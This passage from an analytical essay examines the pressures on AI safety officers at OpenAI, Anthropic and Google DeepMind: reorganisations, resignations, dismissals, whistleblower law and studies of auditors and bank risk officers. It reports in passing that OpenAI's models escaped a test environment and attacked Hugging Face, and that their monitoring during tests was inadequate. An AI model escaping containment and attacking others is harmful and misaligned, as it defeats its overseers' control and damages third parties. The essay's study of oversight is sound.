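The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. Constantin explained in an update to her article on the dispute that the two accounts overlap more than they seem to. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks, such as biological and cyber threats. Nobody appears to have lost a job over the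 change.

This arrangement could work well, because a cybersecurity specialist learns more by working alongside other cybersecurity researchers. But Constantin pointed out that no single team now saw all the risks together. That matters when risks combine, for instance if a model is moderately good at hacking but very good at hiding what it is doing. The leads all report to Saachi Jain, so she would have to notice the combination and find the time and computing power to test for it.

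There is no evidence that any of these moves was a punishment for an unwelcome finding. Madry's new work was important to the company, and ambitious people in fast-growing companies often change jobs. But frequent changes at the top weaken a team, because a new head has to learn which concerns remain unresolved and has had little time to build the standing that Sutskever used to win computing power for his team.

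### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson complained mainly about time when he explained in October 2026 why he had left OpenAI, whereas Leike had complained about computing power. Besides his work on launch reports, Robinson had helped to draft the company's preparedness framework, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In his essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI relied on releasing systems, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. This approach "guarantees periodic failures", he wrote, and the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example.

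Robinson wanted AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft safe, running nuclear reactors or protecting the financial system from collapse. AI companies can't simply copy nuclear procedures, because engineers understand the physics of a reactor far better than anyone understands the inside of a large AI model. But the companies could hire people who know how to organise work in a way that catches a tired employee's errors.

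Robinson also considered whether he should have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that he and his colleagues had been "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes. A schedule can weaken a safety team in this way even when nobody disputes its work. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come partly from outside the company. He did not accuse OpenAI of rewriting his reports, and he described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices.

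OpenAI answered that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," a spokesperson said. The company was also improving the security of its test environments, working more with outside evaluators and monitoring its models more closely during training.

In the week of Robinson's essay, OpenAI shelved a launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. So a safety team inside this reporting line can still produce results that stop a launch. This is strong evidence against the idea that OpenAI's managers always put products first, but weaker evidence about less obvious cases, because managers can ignore a safety officer's unease about a test the model passed much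 more easily than they can ignore a failed test.

Some readers were suspicious of Robinson's motives. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, described online comments demanding that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they own and have sold. One commenter joked that people find their moral compass once their descendants will never need to work.

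Disclosure would be useful, but the joke doesn't show that Robinson was wrong. If people criticise their employers only once they can afford to, colleagues with less money may have the same concerns but keep quiet. On a common four-year schedule, seven-eighths of Robinson's first grant would have vested during his three and a half years at OpenAI, whereas Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares there had vested. Wealth may explain why Robinson felt able to speak, but it can't explain why he chose to warn people about safety instead of retiring quietly.

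### Whom the senior safety officers answer to now

At OpenAI, Jain reports to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the arrangement in a memo to staff. According to Stan, it was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. If Glaese reports to Chen, as the memo suggests, two people sit between Jain and Altman, and both are responsible for making research move quickly. Jain also took over only as interim head, and an interim head who wants the permanent job has a particularly strong reason not to annoy the people who will fill it.

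OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a launch, but it depends on others for information. The company said in September 2024 that its leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. Jain may well attend those briefings, but attending with her managers would not by itself let her call Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, without telling them. The three dismissed researchers did write directly to the committee, but they had already lost their jobs. The outside groups now working inside OpenAI may give current staff another way to be heard, since OpenAI's protocols for these groups cover discussions with employees and the resolution of disputes.

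Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a more formal route to the board. Under the scaling policy that took effect in October 2024, the officer had to notify the directors promptly of any breach that posed a material risk and monitor whether the company devoted enough resources to carrying out the policy. Leike had no such role at OpenAI. But a duty to report breaches doesn't help much when a launch complies with the policy and the officer still thinks it is reckless.

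If Jared Kaplan is still the officer, his reporting line is probably very short, because he is also Anthropic's chief science officer, a post that would normally report to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Threatening his salary would put little pressure on him, since he is a co-founder with about $21 billion in shares. He can probably reach any director he likes. An ordinary employee serving as the officer would have the same formal powers but far less protection, so Anthropic's arrangement may depend heavily on who holds the job.

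Lila Ibrahim, Helen King and Shane Legg lead Google DeepMind's two safety councils. All three work under Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, who reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Ibrahim is also chief operating officer, so she helps to run the business whose projects her council reviews. Alphabet's board could overrule Pichai, but it oversees a company with many other concerns. A safety officer who wanted to speak to the directors privately would have to bypass both Hassabis and Pichai.

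Anthropic and Alphabet are both listed on the Nasdaq. Its rules generally require independent directors to set or recommend the pay of executive officers, who are usually only a handful of people at the top of a company. If a safety officer isn't one of them, managers normally decide her salary, bonus and next grant of shares. The Nasdaq's rules don't apply to OpenAI, which is still private.

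## Dismissal, legal protection and the next job

The managers who set a safety officer's budget and pay can usually dismiss her too. In every US state except Montana, the default rule is employment at will, which lets either side end the job at any time and without a reason unless a contract or statute provides otherwise.

The rule has exceptions. An employer can't dismiss someone because of her race, for example, or because she refused to break the law. But she has to show that this was the real reason, which is hard when the employer doesn't have to give one. If Petra's company dismissed her, she would lose her unvested shares straight away, while a lawsuit over the dismissal could take years.

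### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of its models' attack on Hugging Face, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack independently. Wang was a programme manager.

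A week later, the three fired safety researchers published a four-page letter denying that they had mishandled anything. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reported that they addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee and two internal advisory groups. They also denied telling The Information about concerns over whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model.

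Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

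OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

Later in the month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal. The company had reason to be nervous about leaks, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned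 on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Constantin also reports that the researchers denied giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

Using disappearing messages is weak evidence of leaking model designs, because many people use them for privacy. The missing messages might have settled the question, but without them OpenAI can't show what the researchers sent, and the researchers can't show that it was harmless.

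Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted answers by 13 November. They cited a New York Times report that two unnamed employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

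An outsider can't judge the dismissals without knowing more, including whether any confidential information left the company and whether OpenAI would have dismissed an employee in another role, such as a product manager, for the same conduct. The evidence so far doesn't rule out a breach of the rules or a wish to be rid of a troublesome colleague, and both could have contributed to the same decision.

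The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict auditors' access. That has not happened, and in November OpenAI let METR and three other groups assess its systems from the inside. This counts somewhat against the idea that the company was punishing people simply for contact with outsiders, though a company may welcome official assessors and still dislike its staff talking informally with friends at nonprofits.

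Dismissals like these can frighten colleagues even if OpenAI was right to make them. If Petra saw three colleagues dismissed without explanation, she might raise her estimate of the risk in objecting from 2 percentage points to 10, which would add $400,000 to her expected loss. A clear explanation would let her check whether she had done anything similar. Employers have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but they can still give the dismissed person a full written explanation.

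### Two earlier disputes

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, in April 2024. After a major security incident, he had shared a memo with the board arguing that the company was not protecting its models and technical secrets well enough from foreign spies. *OpenAI #8*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes him saying he "got an official HR warning" for doing so. The company's stated reason for dismissing him was that, months earlier, he had sent a different document, a set of ideas about safety, to outside researchers for comment. Aschenbrenner said he had removed anything sensitive from that document, and that OpenAI told him the security memo was why it was dismissing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

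If Aschenbrenner's account of that conversation is accurate, it is the most direct evidence in any of these cases that raising a concern contributed to a dismissal. But the account is his recollection of what someone told him, and no court has examined it.

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, in January 2026 over an allegation that she had discriminated against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal reported that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, partly because she doubted that the company could keep out material involving children. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation in a case like hers, because people in policy jobs regularly object to products, so almost any dismissal would follow an objection.

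Aschenbrenner's case and the 2026 dismissals both involved disputes over information that employees shared with researchers outside the company. Safety staff often share information this way, because outsiders run tests, review methods and comment on drafts. A safety officer therefore has many more chances than most engineers to break a confidentiality rule, or to give her employer a plausible reason to say that she did.

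### What California's SB 53 protects

In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a California law that protects some employees who report problems. The law also requires certain developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and report serious incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025).

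Those employees are the people "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the statute's text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A safety officer clearly qualifies, but Jacob Coxon, who researched how to train models at Anthropic, might not have. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking but not reports of dangers that break no law.

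A covered employee may report a breach of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk even if the company isn't breaking any law. She needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, so she is still protected if she makes an honest and reasonable mistake. She may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a colleague in a covered job who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. The company may not punish her for reporting or use a contract to stop her.

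Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* defines them as those with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline in 2024, but the statute also requires a developer to give the person who reported a problem monthly updates. At least once a quarter, the developer must show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. Luskin (2025) welcomed the secure channel and the requirement that companies tell staff about their rights, but otherwise criticized the law's whistleblower terms.

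Quarterly reporting to directors can be too slow when a launch is near. If Petra files an anonymous report ten days before the release date, the company can comply with the law by showing it to the directors two months after the model is out.

The rules of proof favour the employee. She has to show only that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal, even if the company had other reasons. The company must then prove, by the tougher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. In a case like Korbak's, a real breach of the information rules might be enough, but the company would have to show how it had treated other people who did the same thing, which outsiders can't see in the OpenAI dispute.

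A court can also grant a temporary order while the case continues, and it must consider whether the dismissal is frightening other covered employees. Such an order could be worth a lot to someone in Petra's position, because if it put her back in her job, her shares might keep vesting during the lawsuit.

### An objection to a lawful launch

Suppose Petra's safeguards stop 97 of 100 attacks and the company has met every legal requirement, but she thinks the launch is reckless. Whether SB 53 protects her depends on what the three successful attackers were trying to do.

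The law probably protects a safety officer who reports that a model gave someone expert-level help with a biological weapon. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Expert help with biological weapons is one of the dangers it lists.

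If the attackers used the model to help them break into hospitals' computers, she may have no protection. The law counts a cyberattack only when the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so an attack directed by criminals doesn't count, however many patients it harms. The law also doesn't count harm that builds up through separate incidents. If a chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides in a year, none of them would come near the threshold.

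Petra might instead rely on the company's own framework. A large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its published framework, so she could report a missed test even if the danger was small. But the company can rewrite the framework. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development under certain conditions. After that, an employee who thought those conditions had been met could no longer report the company for failing to pause.

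Even a fully protected report may achieve little. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaches its duties, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If the launch is dangerous but lawful, the state has no breach to penalise and no power under SB 53 to stop the release, so the launch would go ahead even if the law protected Petra's job.

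The law also does not protect her if she takes her concern to METR, a journalist or a friend at Redwood Research. It protects her for disclosing information, but her most important act may be refusing to sign. If she writes a memo to her manager explaining the refusal, the memo may count as a disclosure, but the company could say that it replaced her for holding up a lawful launch, not for anything she wrote. A careful safety officer in California should therefore put her reasons in writing, describe the danger in the law's terms and send them to someone with authority over her before sending them to anyone else.

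### Federal, European and British rules

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors across the country who report a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so Petra's warning about hospitals would have a much better chance of qualifying. It also covers security weaknesses that could let foreigners steal AI technology, which was the subject of Aschenbrenner's memo. A worker who won her case could get her job back with double back pay, and the company could not force her into private arbitration. The act is still a bill, and if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

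European staff have stronger rights. Since August 2026 the European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of its AI Act. A worker can go straight to a regulator, and can go public if the regulator fails to act or the danger is imminent. If her employer then dismisses her, it has to prove that the dismissal was not retaliation. The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A launch with inadequate safeguards may therefore be unlawful in Europe even where it would be lawful in California, so a safety officer can more easily present her objection as a report of lawbreaking.

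Most of the people who make these decisions work in San Francisco, though. They could report anonymously to the European AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for such models. But SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to a foreign regulator, and a European court would have difficulty reinstating someone in a California job.

British law protects Google DeepMind's London staff who tell their employer about a danger, if they reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered and that telling their employer is in the public interest. They don't have to predict 50 casualties or show that anyone broke the law. When a launch is lawful but risky, this is the clearest protection that safety staff at any of these companies have.

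### Where former OpenAI safety staff went

A safety officer who expects to find a good job quickly has less need to sue. The best-known people who left safety roles at OpenAI all found other work.

| Person | After OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Founded a research nonprofit, joined the US government, then the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | Anthropic, then the start-up Thinking Machines Lab |
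| Ilya Sutskever | Founded Safe Superintelligence, a rival laboratory |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit |
| Miles Brundage | Founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Founded an investment fund |

Government is a smaller but important destination. Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, both formerly of OpenAI, took senior posts at what is now the UK AI Security Institute.

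These careers show that people can continue working in AI after resigning in public or being dismissed, but they are much weaker evidence about ordinary staff. Sutskever could raise a billion dollars within months because investors knew his reputation. A tester two years out of university who loses her job over a blocked launch can't found a laboratory, and the press won't report where she goes next.

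Brundage had a reason other than pay for choosing a nonprofit. He hoped to warn people about AI more effectively, because others often dismiss such warnings "as hype when they come from industry", he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2024). An officer may therefore gain public credibility by leaving, even though she loses access to unreleased models.

### Does demand from rivals make officers freer?

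Leike announced his move to Anthropic less than two weeks after he publicly accused OpenAI of neglecting safety. Such moves are easy in California because its courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that stop people working for competitors. By contrast, Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had bound some staff in London to agreements that kept them from joining a rival for up to a year while they received full pay.

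If Petra's company dismisses her after two years, she loses $5 million in unvested shares that she would have received over the next two. If a rival then hires her on the terms she started with, a $400,000 salary and $4 million of shares over four years, she receives $2 million of the new shares in those two years and is $3 million worse off than if she had stayed. If her only offer is from a nonprofit that pays $200,000 and no equity, she is $5.4 million worse off.

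If objecting raises her chance of dismissal by 10 points, the expected loss is $300,000 in the first case and $540,000 in the second. She also loses $300,000 if a delay lowers the share price by 3%, so objecting costs her $600,000 or $840,000 in total. With the inputs used earlier, she would block the launch at a 6% chance of an accident if she could count on the rival, and at 8.4% if she couldn't. The rival's demand therefore makes her noticeably more willing to object, but still much less willing than if she had no fear of dismissal, when she would block the launch at 3%.

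That depends on the rival wanting to hire her. Leike had criticised only OpenAI, and a competitor that presents itself as the careful company has good reason to hire such a critic. Someone who says that every laboratory is at fault, as Coxon nearly did, has criticised all her likely employers. The job market may therefore give people considerable freedom to criticise one company, but much less to criticise the race between companies.

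A reputation for blocking launches could help or hurt a safety officer's chances of getting another job. An executive whose company has just had an embarrassing accident might want an officer known for refusing to approve launches, but one trying to catch up with a competitor probably wouldn't. Officers can't know which kind of executive will be hiring. References add to the risk, because a future employer will often ask the managers whose launches the officer delayed.

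Demand for safety officers can also disappear. If AI companies stopped growing, or decided that models could run most of the safety tests, an officer who had counted on an offer from a rival company would have to rely on legal protection, her savings and nonprofits.

### Outside groups and laboratory wealth

Nonprofits that study AI safety give officers somewhere to work besides the laboratories, but they also depend on the laboratories, first of all for access. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes one obvious conflict of interest, but it can examine an unreleased model only if the developer allows it. A group that publishes a harsh report might worry about losing access. A group that studies several laboratories can continue with the others if one refuses access, but it can't substitute their models for the ones it can no longer examine.

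These groups also need informal contact with people inside AI companies. A researcher who hears from staff that a company changed its training method can ask better questions than one who learns it from a press release. If OpenAI's staff now avoid such conversations because of the October dismissals, outside groups will lose information even where their official access improves.

Some of AI safety's most important donors have owned stakes in AI laboratories for years. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune supports the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, invested early in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has funded many safety grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was also an early investor in the company.

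Anthropic's listing could greatly increase this dependence. If its employees gave just 5% of the roughly $23 billion they have pledged to AI safety, spread over ten years, that would be about $115 million a year. METR's largest publicly announced grant in 2024 was about $17 million and covered several years. Nobody knows how much of the pledged money will go to safety groups, since donors can choose global health or animal welfare instead. But even a small fraction would pay the salaries of a large part of the field.

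Suppose a group with a budget of $10 million gets $6 million of it from Anthropic shareholders, who give the same number of shares every year. The group publishes a report that lowers the company's share price by 3%. Its income falls by $180,000, which it can easily survive. If the report annoys the donors so much that they stop giving, the group loses the whole $6 million, so it depends far more on their goodwill than on the share price.

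The group's independence depends heavily on who those donors are. If one founder gives the entire $6 million, the group has a strong reason to keep that person happy. If 20 employees give $300,000 each, the group loses only 3% of its budget when one of them stops giving in anger. Many of these donors also want to hear criticism. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly supported Coxon's warning while they worked at Anthropic, and people like them are unlikely to punish a nonprofit for finding a fault in the company's models.

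Having many donors doesn't protect a group if the donors all share the same opinion, though. People who chose to work at Anthropic mostly believe that a careful company should build powerful AI before a careless one does. They may be happy to fund research that finds flaws in their employer's models, but less interested in research that questions whether the company should exist. This can affect the field without any donor threatening anyone, because groups that share the donors' view grow faster and hire more people.

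Anthropic's standard for outside reviewers would exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company. A nonprofit that expects donations of Anthropic shares doesn't own them yet, so it might technically meet that standard, even if half its staff would lose their jobs without the donations. If Petra were dismissed from Anthropic, gave up her shares and joined such a group, her pay would still depend on Anthropic shares, donated by her former colleagues.

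## Evidence from auditors, bankers, regulators and aircraft engineers

Researchers have hardly studied AI safety officers, but they have long studied other people who check the work of whoever pays them, including company accountants, pollution auditors, bank risk officers and the Boeing engineers who certify Boeing's own aircraft. The studies vary widely in quality, and some of the best known look weaker in light of later research.

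### Stock options and whistleblowing

When a company falsifies its accounts, ordinary employees are often the first to notice. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) tested whether companies use stock options to keep them quiet. Options are worth more when the share price rises, and the price usually falls when a fraud comes to light, so employees with options stand to lose money if anyone reports the fraud.

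The sample covered 663 firms sued over alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011. They issued 14% more options during the periods of alleged misreporting, according to Fortune (2017). The gap was wider in simple averages, with options for ordinary employees making up 2.49% of all shares at the sued firms and 1.62% at comparison firms. Among the sued firms, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

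The main weakness is that companies did not grant the options at random. A company that inflates its profits often has a high share price and little cash, and either could lead it to pay staff in options even if it had no intention of buying their silence. Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the paper, called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. The sample also excludes firms whose fraud was never discovered, so it could miss the cases where options were most effective at keeping staff quiet.

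Later work makes the innocent explanations somewhat less likely. *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that when ordinary employees received more of their pay in options, their firms did more to manage earnings. They did this mostly through business decisions, which can include cutting research to reach a profit target, and less through accounting entries. Neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained the link, and it was weaker at firms under closer monitoring.

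*How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, a conference paper, makes a reasonable argument that employees with stock should be keener to report fraud, because shareholders gain in the long run when someone stops it early. But the research it cites, including the study by Call and colleagues, mostly suggests that stock makes employees less likely to report it.

News also moves the value of options more sharply than the value of the shares that many AI companies now grant. Suppose Petra has options to buy shares at $200 when they trade at $250. She would gain $50 from each option if she used it today. If the share price fell 3%, to $242.50, her gain would fall 15%, to $42.50. The same amount held in ordinary shares would fall only 3%. The results for options may therefore overstate the effect of an equal value of shares, although safety staff at AI companies often hold far more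 than the ordinary employees in these studies.

Employees who hide a fraud usually know that something is wrong, so this research is evidence about whether Petra would keep quiet about a failure she had recognised. It is much weaker evidence about whether her shares would lead her to consider blocking 97 out of 100 attacks good enough.

### Choosing, paying and rechecking the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system worked very badly. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were apparently reporting measurements they had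 never taken.

Independent engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Among plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere, the true average for one standard measure of water pollution was 191 milligrams per litre, more than six times the limit of 30.

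The researchers then worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 factories. They chose about half at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it could not shop around for a lenient one.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a fee from the factory.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
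4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. The factories also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties.

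These results can't be attributed only to the change in who paid the auditors, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The changes also depended on one another. If factories had still chosen their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would have won more work even if a central fund paid the fees. A factory could also have secretly paid an auditor if nobody had rechecked the readings.

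Two comparisons provide some evidence about the effects of the separate parts, though it is weaker than the main result because neither comparison was part of the random assignment. The pollution that auditors reported rose sharply at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began. Auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked also became more accurate at factories outside the new system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check there too.

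An AI company could recheck safety tests in much the same way. Suppose Petra reports that the safeguards blocked 97 of 100 attacks, but seven of those 97 actually succeeded. If a second team checked the records of 20 of the 97, chosen at random, it would have about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the seven. Rechecking can't settle whether 97 would have been good enough, because that is a judgement with no true reading to compare it with.

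The experiment also shows a weakness in agreeing on a pass mark before testing begins. Gujarat's auditors had a clear pass mark in the legal limit, so they knew which number to write down. Someone independent still has to check the result.

Similar problems appear in richer countries with much more sophisticated checkers. Companies usually pay the credit rating agencies that rate them. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, looked at companies whose loans become more expensive if their rating falls. The agencies were less likely to downgrade these companies, and slower to do so, when a downgrade would raise their borrowing costs, especially for the agencies' most profitable clients. Legal settlements between the major agencies and the US government had not stopped this.

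### When people believe their own biased judgement

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) examines people who may have been trying to be fair, unlike an auditor who invents a pollution reading and knows it is false.

They first gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms five difficult hypothetical cases that accounting rules did not settle. Half the auditors read that the company in the case had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time on average, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

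The auditors had strong reason to be strict, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and their consent forms were titled "Auditor independence and bias". Real clients might therefore have a larger effect. But the cases were imaginary, and the difference was only modestly larger than chance could easily produce. When the auditors worked out the correct accounting themselves, their answers also favoured the side they worked for, but not by a statistically significant amount.

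The next experiment tested whether money caused the bias. It put 112 volunteers in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents first gave public advice on what a fictional company was worth. Then they gave the researchers a private estimate, with a $3 bonus if it was close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, even though they had the same information and would have earned more by being accurate.

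Some agents received a flat $9, some earned more if their side got a better price, and others hoped their client would reward them afterwards. These arrangements made no significant difference to the private estimates, and even the agents on a flat fee leaned towards their own side.

That result does not show that money is harmless. The study had 56 agents across six combinations of role and pay, or about nine per combination, so only a large effect would have shown up. The sums were also tiny, and someone who isn't swayed by a few dollars may still be swayed by $5 million in unvested shares.

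In a third experiment, with new volunteers and flat pay for every agent, the agents underestimated their own bias. The sellers' agents thought their role had raised their estimates by about $1.1 million, but their estimates averaged $2.4 million above the experts' figure. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.6 million, but they were $2.6 million too low. When the agents could bet on their accuracy, 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were.

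If a safety officer like Petra gave up her shares, part of the problem would therefore remain, because she would still work for the company that wants the launch, with colleagues who have spent months preparing it. Asking her to correct for her own bias would help only a little, because she would probably correct too little.

The agents in these experiments also argued for one side in public before they judged the question in private, and Moore and colleagues think the arguments stayed in their minds. Safety staff can be in a similar position if they write the public report defending a model's safety and then have to decide whether new test results undermine it. A company could reduce this pressure by having one person write the case for a launch and another judge it.

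### The rank and pay of bank risk officers

High pay might make a checker more dependent on an employer, but it can also be a sign that colleagues have to take the checker seriously. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) examined this in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* at 72 listed US banking groups, which together held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007.

Ellul and Yerramilli scored how strong each bank's risk management was in each year from 1994 to 2009. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and one of the bank's five best-paid people, and if the officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. They excluded share and option awards from the officer's pay in that comparison. The score also rose if the board's risk committee met often and had an independent member with experience in finance.

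During the financial crisis, banks that had scored well beforehand had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and smaller losses on the worst days for their shares. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite research finding that mortgage borrowers defaulted less often when the lender's risk manager received a larger share of top executives' pay.

A cautious bank might both promote its risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, without either causing the other. To test for this, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time and used other statistical methods. They concluded that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole pattern. Their score still combines too many things to show the effect of any one of them. One version included whether risk management reported to the board, but only as one of seven components.

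The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, allowed a more direct test. It required US banking groups with more than $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. In *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that did not, and found no evidence that either requirement reduced risk.

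This counts heavily against the idea that creating the post is enough, but it is weaker evidence about risk officers than about risk committees. One of the best methods compares banks just above and just below the size threshold, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues found too few banks near $50 billion to use it for risk officers.

The two studies can both be right. A law can make a bank appoint a risk officer, but the bank may give the post to someone its traders ignore. Ellul and Yerramilli measured rank and pay, which a bank gives more readily to someone it intends to listen to. By the same reasoning, a law that merely required AI companies to name a safety officer might achieve very little. Raising the officer's pay might not help much either, if the company did so only to satisfy the law.

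### Checking a future employer

Credit analysts sometimes leave a rating agency for a company whose debt they rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, tested whether these analysts had rated their future employers too favorably. They used other agencies' ratings to estimate what an unbiased analyst would have given. The analysts had inflated the ratings of the firms that later hired them, but apparently not those of the other firms they covered.

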